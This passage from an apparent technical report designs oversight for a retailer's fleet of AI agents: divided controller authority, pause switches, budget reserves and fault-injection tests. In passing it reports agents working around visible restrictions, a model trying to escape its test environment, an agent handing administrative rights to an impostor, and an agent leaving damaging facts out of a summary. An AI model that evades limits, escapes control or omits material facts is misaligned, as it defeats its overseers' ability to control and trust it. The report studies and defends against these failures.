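| Tallam | Average decision takes 5 to 15 microseconds | Simulates the agent and the four planes; no existing policy language can express all the rules |
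| Kaptein and colleagues | None | Nobody has checked the violation probabilities against real cases |
| Oswal and Cadeddu | None | A few private pilots; the check of what agents are made of isn't connected yet |
| Goujon | None; the target is 500 milliseconds for 95% of authorizations | No empirical results |

Tallam timed 20,000 decisions for each of five delegation chain lengths, using a policy with 32 clauses. An agent's action usually takes between 100 milliseconds and several seconds, so the decision adds almost no delay. Carrying out the decision takes longer. Tallam estimates tens of milliseconds to issue a credential, up to hundreds for a live check of the machine, and possibly seconds to classify individual records. The benchmark left out these steps, so it shows only that the central decision is fast.

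Oswal and Cadeddu's system has another delay because it signs every decision and links it to the one before, so decisions have to be processed one at a time. Returning the answer before signing would be faster but would leave the record briefly unprotected against tampering. The system also needs a small helper program beside every agent to manage its credentials, and Oswal and Cadeddu call this requirement the largest obstacle to adoption.

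Tallam's other tests checked whether the program follows its own rules. It calculated permissions correctly for 5,000 random delegation chains and rejected 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission the sender didn't have. In 2,000 trials that each deleted one record from a log, linking the records detected 88.2 percent of the deletions. It missed deletions at the end of the log, which an attacker would probably target first after a harmful action. Regularly certifying the latest record raised detection to 100 percent.

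The most valuable check in Tallam's design is reviewing a plan before the agent starts, but few agent frameworks expose the plan. This may be the design's most important limit, and it is outside Tallam's control. Most frameworks let an outside program intervene only when the agent calls a tool. By the time the agent tries to send the email, it has already read the report, and the decider can still block the email only if it kept a record of this.

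The context supplied for a decision can also be incomplete in ways that no framework fixes. In another of Forrester's tests, an agent asks a manager to approve a vendor and mentions the vendor's low price, fast delivery and existing relationship with the company. The agent leaves out a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit. A central program that relied on the agent's summary would make the same mistake as the manager.

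None of these works compares split and joint control of the same agents, and Jing's experiment tested a chain of checks on single actions. Tallam proposed comparing the five-plane design with four kinds of existing protection on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security tests, but did not run the comparison. One of the four, CaMeL, tracks how data flows through a single agent. Tallam cites a result in which CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. This gives some idea of how much tighter control reduces task completion, but it doesn't show whether the control should be joint.

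A useful experiment would have to vary authority and information separately, because a central decider usually has more of both. It could run the same fleet on the same tasks in four versions, combining either separate controllers or a single controller with either private or shared information. The tasks should include slow services, tight budgets and attacks spread over several agents. If sharing information prevented most violations without joint authority, the retailer could keep its three controllers and focus on the shared record.

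## A worked division of authority for a fleet of agents

The retailer can keep its three controllers if it reassigns a few levers among them, lets each one stop an agent, and gives them all the same record of events. The design below combines rules from data centers, cloud operations, aviation, banking and agent software. Nobody has tested the full combination, and the numbers are made up.

Besides the controllers, the design includes a risk manager and a change gate. The risk manager, who has a deputy on every shift, makes the decisions that don't belong to any controller. The change gate is a small program that checks every request to change a setting against fixed rules. It never chooses a setting itself, so if it crashes, the agents keep working under their current settings.

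| Lever | Who may move it | Who may veto | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily spending cap | Cost | Risk manager | Health, behavior |
| Monitoring budget | Risk manager | Nobody | All three controllers |
| Retry limit | Cost | Nobody, between 0 and 4 | Health, behavior |
| Conversation history resent each turn | Cost | Behavior | Health |
| Model choice | Health | Behavior; cost, if the forecast bill exceeds the cap | Risk manager |
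| Number of agent copies | Health | Cost, above 60 copies | Behavior |
| Restart | Health | Anyone who has paused the agent | Cost, behavior |
| Tool permissions and refund ceiling | Behavior | Risk manager, for any loosening | Cost, health |
| Credentials | Behavior | Risk manager, for new access | Health |
| Pause | Any controller or the risk manager, each with a separate switch | Nobody | Everyone |
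| Resume | Whoever paused the agent | Anyone whose own switch is still off | Everyone |

Each adjustable setting has one owner because two owners can keep overwriting each other's changes, as the data-center power managers did. A veto can block a change but can't set a different value, so it doesn't create a second owner. If a veto holder doesn't respond within five minutes, the gate allows a change that tightens control and refuses one that loosens it, which includes switching to a new model. Yang proposes a similar asymmetry, in which an agent's authority can shrink immediately but needs the owner's approval to grow.

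The cost controller sets retries and the health controller chooses the model, which reverses the retailer's original assignment. This arrangement was stable in the two-lever example, but the retailer should measure the real effects first and keep the original assignment if the results support it. The behavior controller has a veto over the model and the conversation history because both can change refund decisions, an effect the two-lever example leaves out.

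### Stopping and resuming

An agent runs only while all four pause switches are on. Anyone may stop it because the first sign of a fault can appear in any loop, and pausing one agent usually does little harm.

But when everyone may press the stop button, it's possible that nobody will. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a subway station near Boston where, for more than twenty minutes, riders passed a man caught in an escalator without pressing the marked stop button. Each controller therefore has a list of readings that require it to act. For example, the cost controller must pause an agent that spends $5 on one case, and the behavior controller must pause one that pays the same refund twice.

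Anthropic already uses an automatic stop with a narrower purpose. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model under test tries to escape its environment. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Perez points out that stopping an agent in one place can leave activity running elsewhere, so the retailer's switches revoke the agent's credentials, block its tool calls and make the health controller cut its copies to zero. Credentials also expire after ten minutes, in case the revocation fails. The switches accept only signed orders, never ones that arrive in a conversation. In one case Perez cites, an agent deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name.

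Only whoever used a switch to pause an agent may turn that switch back on, because the others may know only that the agent is idle. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments, including laws and company frameworks, and found none that fully explains when a stopped system may resume. Before a restart, the retailer requires a recorded cause for the stop and a repair that has passed a test. After a fleet-wide stop, 4 agents return first, then 12, then all 40. Anthropic also restored access in stages in the summer of 2026, after a US government order led it to withdraw two models. According to Perez, it first trained a classifier to block the bypass that the government had cited.

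A cost pause can end automatically when the next day's budget begins, but a behavior pause never expires. If the controller that paused an agent has crashed or has a faulty sensor, the risk manager may override that controller's switch for an hour at a time.

### A budget the cost controller can't cut

To avoid the financial pressure that NASA's safety offices faced, the retailer pays for refund reviews and other monitoring from a separate account that only the risk manager can change.

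Suppose customers make 300 refund claims an hour, and each review costs 5 cents. That comes to $360 a day, so a $400 daily budget leaves a small margin. On a sale day with twice as many claims, reviews would cost $720, and the risk manager would need to raise the budget beforehand. If the money runs out, new refunds wait. The behavior controller can't raise the budget itself, because a reviewer stuck in a loop could then spend without limit.

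The monitors also need their own machines and login service. Otherwise, the health controller could take their computing power during a busy hour, with much the same effect as cutting their budget.

### The shared record

The record has an entry for each setting and each agent. The entry for the retry limit might give its value (2), version (41), owner (cost), time of change (14:05) and reason (spending 12 percent over target). It also includes an assumption, such as "the payment service is working normally". If a learned controller can't provide its assumptions, Belter and Głąbowski suggest treating its decision as valid only until conditions change.

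Each request to change a setting includes the version the controller last read. The gate compares versions and writes the new value in a single step, so a delayed program can't overwrite a newer value, as one did at AWS. The gate also checks that the assumptions still hold.

Belter and Głąbowski list five possible outcomes: accept, modify, delay, reject and roll back. In their example, an energy controller plans to turn off a radio carrier just before another controller predicts a surge in traffic. The system lowers the carrier's power instead, which saves some energy and keeps the carrier available. Rolling back requires a record of the previous state and a tested way to return to it. Refunds are hard to reverse, so the check has to come before the payment.

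The controllers also share measurements, including model spending, the day's refund total, and the number of turns and repeated failures in each case. These would have revealed the kettle loop and the rush of small refunds. If the record goes down, settings stay as they are, but the pause switches still work because they don't depend on it.

### Precedence, action limits and leftover hazards

When two orders conflict, the one higher on this list wins:

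1. Stopping an agent.
2. Limits on refunds, tools and customer data.
3. Recording payments that have already gone out.
4. Service targets.
5. Savings.

Stopping takes priority so that every program follows the same rule, unlike the two crews at Überlingen. Recording a payment rarely conflicts with a stop, because the harness can record it without running the agent.

Limits on the controllers reduce the damage from a bad measurement:

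- The cost controller may change the retry limit by one step every ten minutes.
- The health controller may change the model once a day and remove 10 percent of the agent copies per hour. This limit doesn't apply when it is carrying out a stop.
- The behavior controller may stop the whole fleet at once, but must restart it in stages.

The first two limits also keep the cost and health loops at very different speeds, which helps to stabilize them.

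Each agent gets at most 20 turns per case and must stop after three identical failures. To enforce these limits, the retailer should count every attempt at the gateway that all model calls pass through, rather than rely on the agent framework's step counter. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalog of 63 budget overruns, reports a test in which none of ten runs finished because the model produced malformed tool calls. The framework's own retries ran out before its step counter could act. Telukunta and colleagues also want spending caps at the gateway rather than in the agent's instructions.

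Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude repeatedly worked around restrictions, so an agent may try to get around a limit it can see. The retailer can still show an agent its remaining budget to help it plan, as long as the agent can't change the figure that the gateway enforces.

Hazards that fit no loop belong to the risk manager. A register lists each known hazard with its measurement, its controller and the lever that controller would use. If any of these is missing, the risk manager is responsible for the hazard until someone fills it in. Reid and colleagues use a similar method, identifying who can act on each risk and describing the gap where nobody can. Some hazards, such as a vendor's unannounced model update, will stay with the risk manager because no controller at the retailer can prevent them.

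### A budget runs out during a refund

An agent has asked the payment service to send $240 under refund number R-481. The service doesn't reply, and the fleet reaches its spending cap.

1. Before the request, the harness saved a checkpoint and reserved 25 cents to finish the case.
2. The cost controller blocks new cases, and the harness marks R-481 as frozen so that no agent can send it again.
3. The harness asks the payment service for the status of R-481.
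4. If the money went out, the harness writes the refund record, and the agent uses the reserve to tell the customer. If the money didn't go out, the payment waits for the next day's budget under the same number. If the service still doesn't respond, the refund stays frozen until a person can check it.

With 40 agents handling one refund each, $10 covers every reserve. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar fund to protect agents against attacks that waste tokens. The fund never refills during a run, because an attacker could otherwise cause interruptions to get more budget. The system also limits recovery attempts and prohibits repeating an action whose outcome is unknown. In experiments, it kept total token use within its limit and still completed ordinary tasks. These results assume that attackers can't tamper with the gateway or the business records.

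The bill for an interrupted model call may also be uncertain. *Agent libOS* (2026) charges the full reserved amount when no better measurement is available. This can overstate spending slightly, but it prevents a series of uncertain charges from exceeding the cap.

### A restart meets a stop

Agent 17 has paid two refunds for one order.

1. The behavior controller turns off its switch for agent 17 and revokes the agent's credentials. The entry for agent 17 moves from version 7 to version 8.
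2. The health controller notices that agent 17 is silent and requests a restart, using version 7.
3. The gate rejects the request because the version is out of date.
4. The health controller reads version 8, finds the stop and sets agent 17's number of copies to zero.
5. If Kubernetes has already restarted the agent, the new copy has no access to the refund tool, because the stop applies to agent 17's identity and not to one running copy.

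The health controller may try to replace the lost capacity, but a new agent with the same instructions could make the same mistake. Each stop therefore includes its scope, which is one agent, every agent with a particular version of the instructions, or the whole fleet.

### A cheaper model makes more mistakes

A vendor offers a model that would cut the fleet's hourly bill from $228 to about $137. But it makes 4.5 improper payments per 1,000 refund claims, whereas the current model makes 0.5. At 300 claims an hour and $240 per improper payment, switching would add $288 an hour in losses, which is more than the $91 it would save.

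1. The cost controller proposes the model, and the health controller, which owns this choice, requests the change.
2. The behavior controller tests the model on 1,000 past claims with known correct answers. The test costs about $137 and pays no refunds.
3. The model approves five improper payments. The limit is one, so the behavior controller vetoes the change.
4. The health controller modifies its request to use the new model only for order lookups. If these account for 60 percent of the bill, the retailer still saves about $55 an hour.
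5. Four agents try the new arrangement for a day, because past conversations can't show how customers will respond to the new model.

The test would reject a model this error-prone about 94 percent of the time, and a model as good as the current one about 9 percent of the time. It would reject a model with 1.5 improper payments per 1,000 claims only 44 percent of the time, even though that rate misses the retailer's target of fewer than one. The retailer needs a longer test to detect differences this small reliably.

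### The behavior controller goes down

The behavior controller sends a signal every ten seconds to show that it is running. It could send these signals without checking anything, so every five minutes it also receives a fake claim that it should refuse.

1. The controller misses three signals, so the refund tool stops accepting ordinary refunds. Agents can still answer questions and look up orders.
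2. Existing pauses remain in force, and nobody can raise the refund ceiling.
3. The health controller restarts the behavior controller.
4. After 40 minutes, the behavior controller is running again and refuses a fake claim. It reviews every refund paid since the last fake claim it correctly refused.
5. The refund tool releases the 200 waiting claims gradually, so that they don't overload the reviewer.

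On an ordinary day, this protection costs more than it saves. If 1 percent of the claims are improper, paying all 200 without review would lose $480, while delaying the 198 legitimate ones would cost $990 in goodwill, at $5 each. The extra $510 is insurance against fraudsters who notice that claims are being paid without review.

The retailer can lower this cost by allowing refunds of up to $20 during an outage. For a $20 refund, waiting is cheaper only if more than 20 percent of claims are improper, compared with about 2 percent for a $240 refund. A $500 limit on total refunds per outage would keep a rush of small claims from becoming expensive.

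### How the alternatives compare

Strict disjoint authority here means the retailer's original table, with no vetoes, shared record or separate monitoring budget. The central controller has authority over every control and has all the information.

| Scenario | Proposed design | Strict disjoint authority | One central controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget runs out during a refund | Customer receives one refund, perhaps late | A second $240 payment is possible | Customer receives one refund, if the controller reserves money to finish |
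| Restart meets a stop | Agent stays stopped | Agent may restart repeatedly | Agent stays stopped |
| Cheaper model makes more mistakes | New model handles only lookups; saves $55 an hour | New model handles everything; net loss of $197 an hour | Rejects this model, but might accept a slightly better one |
| Controller goes down | 200 refund claims wait | Refunds continue without review | All 667 cases wait, or all continue without control |

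The restart conflict could be the most expensive under strictly disjoint authority. If a restart takes one minute and the behavior controller needs three minutes to stop the agent again, the cycle repeats 15 times an hour. One improper $240 refund per cycle would cost $3,600 an hour.

The central controller does as well as the proposed design in the first two scenarios, with fewer rules. In the third, its result depends on how it weighs money against mistakes. The model with 1.5 improper payments per 1,000 claims would save $91 an hour and lose $72, so a controller that minimized total cost would accept it and miss the safety target. The retailer might decide that a net saving of $19 an hour justifies missing the target, but a person should make that choice openly.

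The fourth scenario shows the main weakness of central control, which is that it has a single point of failure. O'Reilly recommends requiring advance approval only for actions that are irreversible or cross a trust boundary, and letting routine steps proceed within fixed limits. A central controller could follow this advice, but the cost and health loops would still stop when it crashed.

### Testing faults in pairs

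The retailer should test the design on recorded traffic with a fake payment service before letting it handle real money. Testing one fault at a time would miss the interactions that make separate controllers risky. Telukunta and colleagues classified 62 incidents involving AI agents and found that 51 involved more than one of their four layers of governance. Those layers aren't the same as the retailer's loops, and language models did the initial classification, but the result is still a good reason to test combinations of faults.

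| Loop | Faults to inject |
|---|---|
| Cost | The bill arrives a day late; the model's price doubles; the fleet reaches its cap at noon |
| Health | The payment service slows down; a health check reports working agents as dead; agents lose their local data when they restart |
| Behavior | The controller crashes; it flags legitimate refunds; the refund ledger stops updating |

The retailer first injects each of the nine faults alone, then each of the 27 pairs that combine faults from two different loops. It starts the second fault while the controllers are still correcting the first, and runs each pair in both orders, for a total of 54 pair tests. It should run the same tests with the same traffic on the proposed design, strict disjoint authority and the central controller.

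| Measure | How to calculate it | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hazards | Planted duplicate payments, payments by stopped agents and unreviewed refunds above the outage limit that go through | None out of 300 |
| False stops | Legitimate cases interrupted per 1,000 | Fewer than 5 |
| Oscillation | Times a setting reverses direction in an hour | At most 2, with the swings shrinking |
| Recovery time | Time from the end of the fault until every target has held for 15 minutes | Under 30 minutes |

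If 300 independent attempts produce no missed hazards, the retailer can have 95 percent confidence that the true miss rate is below about 1 percent. That standard is fair for fixed rules, such as refusing a duplicate refund number, but too strict for the language model's judgment of whether a customer's claim is honest. The retailer should compare that judgment with the model's own results on a day without faults.

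For each pair, the retailer should also calculate

interaction = loss from both faults together − loss from the first alone − loss from the second alone

Suppose a late bill alone costs $40, a slow payment service alone costs $60, and the two together cost $400. The other $300 is due to their interaction, so most of the loss comes from how the controllers react to each other. An engineer can then trace the cause and add it to the hazard register.

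The pause switches need their own tests. The retailer should measure the time from a stop order to the agent's last successful tool call, and check every system the agent can reach. It should also send forged stop orders to confirm that the switches ignore them. Telukunta and colleagues recommend timed drills every quarter, which would also give the risk manager's deputies practice.

If the design passes, four agents can start handling real customers under it. The risk manager should record every surprising event that matches no hazard in the register, because the injected faults cover only hazards someone has already thought of.
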